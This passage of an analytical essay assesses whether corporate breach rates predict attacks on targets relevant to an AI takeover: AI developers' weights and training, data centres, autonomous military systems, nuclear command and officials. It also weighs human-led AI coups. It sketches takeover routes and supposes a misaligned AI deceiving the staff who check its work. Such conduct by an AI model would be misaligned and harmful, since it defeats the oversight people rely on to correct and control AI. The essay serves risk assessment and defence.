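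Each of these targets would supply something a takeover needs. Cloud providers and data centres have the computing power to run many copies of an AI. One update from a software supplier can reach thousands of customers, including some that are hard to attack directly. Laboratories have equipment and materials, and financial firms have money.

These resources are hard to turn into control. A thief who takes a billion dollars from an exchange still has to spend it without the police noticing, and a government can cut the power to a data centre once it knows who is using it. Armies and courts would still answer to the government. Kokotajlo argues similarly against Buterin that a France whose power grid resists hacking must still be able to beat the AI's robots and drones. An AI with only money and computers would likewise eventually face somebody else's army.

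Softer targets would therefore be enough if the AI could use them to build its own force, or if it never had to fight because the people in charge kept cooperating. Neither is a breach as Verizon defines it. If a minister gives an AI system more authority after a year of good results, that is a policy decision, perhaps a mistaken one, and surveys of hacked companies don't measure how often ministers make such decisions.

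### AI developers

AI developers matter to every version of this argument. They hold the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, and decide how to train the next model and what it may do. But they are young companies that have grown fast, hire internationally and do most of their work on connected networks.

RAND's 2024 study of how to protect model weights defined five security levels that are still commonly used as a benchmark. A developer at level 1 can stop amateurs. Level 3 should hold against organised criminals and insiders, level 4 against the routine operations of the most capable states, and level 5 against those states' top-priority operations. RAND thought that no developer could reach level 5 at the time, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

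Developers themselves claim less than level 5 security. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced its ASL-3 security standard, whose more than 100 controls include a two-person rule for access to weights and limits on how fast data can leave its systems. The standard is meant to protect against most criminal and other non-state attackers, but not against sophisticated insiders or states that target the company specifically. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework uses RAND's levels to recommend protections, with higher levels for models that could speed up AI research. These recommendations don't show which level the company has reached.

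Outside judgements were harsher. In April 2025 the consultancy Gladstone AI warned that the main American data centres and laboratories were vulnerable to Chinese espionage and sabotage, relying partly on interviews with unnamed people. AI 2027 put its fictional leading company at level 2, which it described as typical of a fast-growing technology firm with about 3,000 staff. Neither assessment is an audit, and both are old for an industry that changes this quickly.

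A court case gives firmer evidence about insiders. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. Over about a year, he had copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while developing ties with Chinese technology firms. One employee could take valuable information even though Google had far more security staff than most AI companies. But the files weren't model weights, and nothing suggests that he could have changed how Google trained its models.

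The difference between information access and control access is especially important here because someone who steals weights can run a copy elsewhere, without the developer's monitoring, while someone who can alter training could make every future copy behave differently. A two-person rule on weights doesn't protect training unless the developer also applies one there.

Company breach rates probably carry over well to gaining a first foothold at an AI developer, since staff use ordinary email and an attacker can target thousands of them. The rates carry over less well to stealing the model weights, because the developer has put extra controls between an ordinary account and its most valuable files. But these controls are newer than those of a nuclear force, and Anthropic's description of its controls leaves out the spies who would matter most.

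Breach rates at ordinary companies matter even less if the attacker is the developer's own AI. That AI may already write code, run experiments and help train its successor. It would need to deceive the people who check its work, which is more like an insider threat than phishing by a stranger.

### Military roles that states hand over

Much of Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, which Davidson and Finnveden wrote with Rose Hadshar, also describes takeovers that don't require break-ins. The report is mainly about people using AI to seize power. Leaders have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them might refuse. If AI systems do their work instead, a small group could take power without the cooperation of many people.

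In The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson discusses three ways an AI-enabled coup could happen. A head of state or the head of a company could demand AI systems loyal to them personally. Somebody could hide a loyalty in systems that others believe are safe. Or a few people could get exclusive access to AI that is exceptionally good at strategy, persuasion or designing weapons. The interview puts the likelihood of such a coup at about 10% over the next 30 years. This is an expert's judgement rather than a base rate, because no AI-enabled coup has ever happened.

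A misaligned AI could exploit the same arrangements. If an army has replaced many of its soldiers with machines that run on one developer's models, a fault in those models could give the AI control of force that the state supplied deliberately. The first half of premise 4 would then be true, since the takeover would pass through a hardened target, but this would not be reassuring because the safeguards against outsiders would not apply.

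One route in the report does require a break-in. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies it to Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The report describes a future in which armies have widely deployed fully autonomous military systems. An attacker with strong enough hacking abilities could then disable some of these systems and seize others during a constitutional crisis. The attacker wouldn't need to defeat the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with good timing and few military resources, but it would have to compromise many systems at once.

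States can prevent much of this by refusing to make AI systems that powerful or that uniform. Finnveden thinks a government might well buy military AI from several companies, so that different units run on different systems. That would lower *b*, provided the systems didn't cooperate. Kokotajlo agrees that the United States could build up forces that would survive the failure of one company's AI, but he predicts it won't, because doing so would slow it down against China and leaders would already trust the systems they had.

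Nuclear forces are a partial exception because governments have promised to keep humans in control of launches, but AI's role in these forces isn't settled. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a meeting at which experts from government, industry and universities saw considerable room for policy to reduce the risks of using AI in nuclear command.

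### How far company rates transfer

The table gives judgments of how well the breach rate at ordinary companies would predict attackers' success against each target. Success here means getting in, whether or not that would be enough for a takeover.

| Target | Access a takeover would need | Closest reference class | Do company rates transfer? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software suppliers | Control over what customers install | Technology companies | Well | Staff are easy to reach and networks are connected |
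| Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges | Control of payments | Financial companies | Partly | Staff are reachable, but large payments often need several approvals |
| Data centres and cloud providers | Control of computing power | Large technology companies | Partly | Ordinary staff, but close monitoring, and the owner can cut the power |
| AI developers | Information (weights) and control (training and permissions) | Technology companies that states target | Partly | Well for a first foothold, less well for weights or training |
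| Laboratories and chemical plants | Control of equipment and materials | Industrial firms and universities | Partly | Offices resemble other offices, but production needs physical work |
| Classified networks | Information, then control of connected systems | Known intrusions into isolated networks | Poorly | Only people who move data or equipment across the gap can let malware in |
| Intelligence agencies | Mostly information | Known betrayals by cleared people | Poorly | Betrayal is rare, and nobody has published a rate for deception |
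| Autonomous military systems | Control of many at once | No public record | Poorly | Shared software could make them fail together |
| Nuclear command | Control of weapons, or a genuine order given for false reasons | False warnings and lapses in safeguards | Poorly | A launch needs codes and several people |
| Senior officials | Willing use of their authority | No good count | Poorly | Granting authority is a decision, not a breach |

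Most of the targets where company breach rates transfer best would give an attacker resources rather than direct command of force. AI developers are an exception, because compromising one could affect every organisation that uses its models, including some in the lower half of the table.

### The weakest link

The hardest targets give more protection if an attacker needs all of the targets than if any one is enough. Suppose there are three targets, with chances of success of 0.1%, 10% and 30%, and the attempts are independent. An attacker who needs only one of them has about a 37% chance of succeeding, while an attacker who needs all three has a 0.003% chance.

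**P(any one) = 1 − (0.999 × 0.9 × 0.7) ≈ 37%**

**P(all three) = 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.003%**

Making the hardest target perfectly secure lowers the attacker's overall chance of success only from 37.06% to 37.00% if breaching any one target is enough, but to zero if the attacker needs all three. If the hardest target were instead as easy to breach as the easiest, at 30%, the chance of breaching at least one would rise to about 56%, and the chance of breaching all three would rise 300-fold, to 0.9%.

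People can agree about how secure nuclear command is and still disagree about the danger, because they disagree about which targets a takeover would need. A low breach rate at nuclear command is reassuring if an AI must control nuclear weapons, or at least neutralise them. It matters much less if control of one leading AI developer would be enough.

A takeover could probably happen by several routes, each with several steps. One route might go from a software supplier to a military network and then to the weapons on it. Another might go from an AI developer to officials who trust its AI. An attacker can choose any route but has to complete every step of it, so a strong safeguard protects only against the routes that pass through it.

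The second half of premise 4 adds a further step, because breaching a target may not be enough for a takeover. In an invented example, an attacker has a 30% chance of breaching a supplier and a 1% chance of turning that breach into lasting control, so this route has a 0.3% chance of success. The attacker also has a 0.1% chance of compromising a launch system, and control of it would be enough half the time, so that route has a 0.05% chance. The supplier is the greater danger by a factor of six, although the breach rates alone would suggest a factor of 300. Public breach figures can help estimate the chance of breaching the supplier, but no existing record can supply the chance of turning that breach into lasting control.
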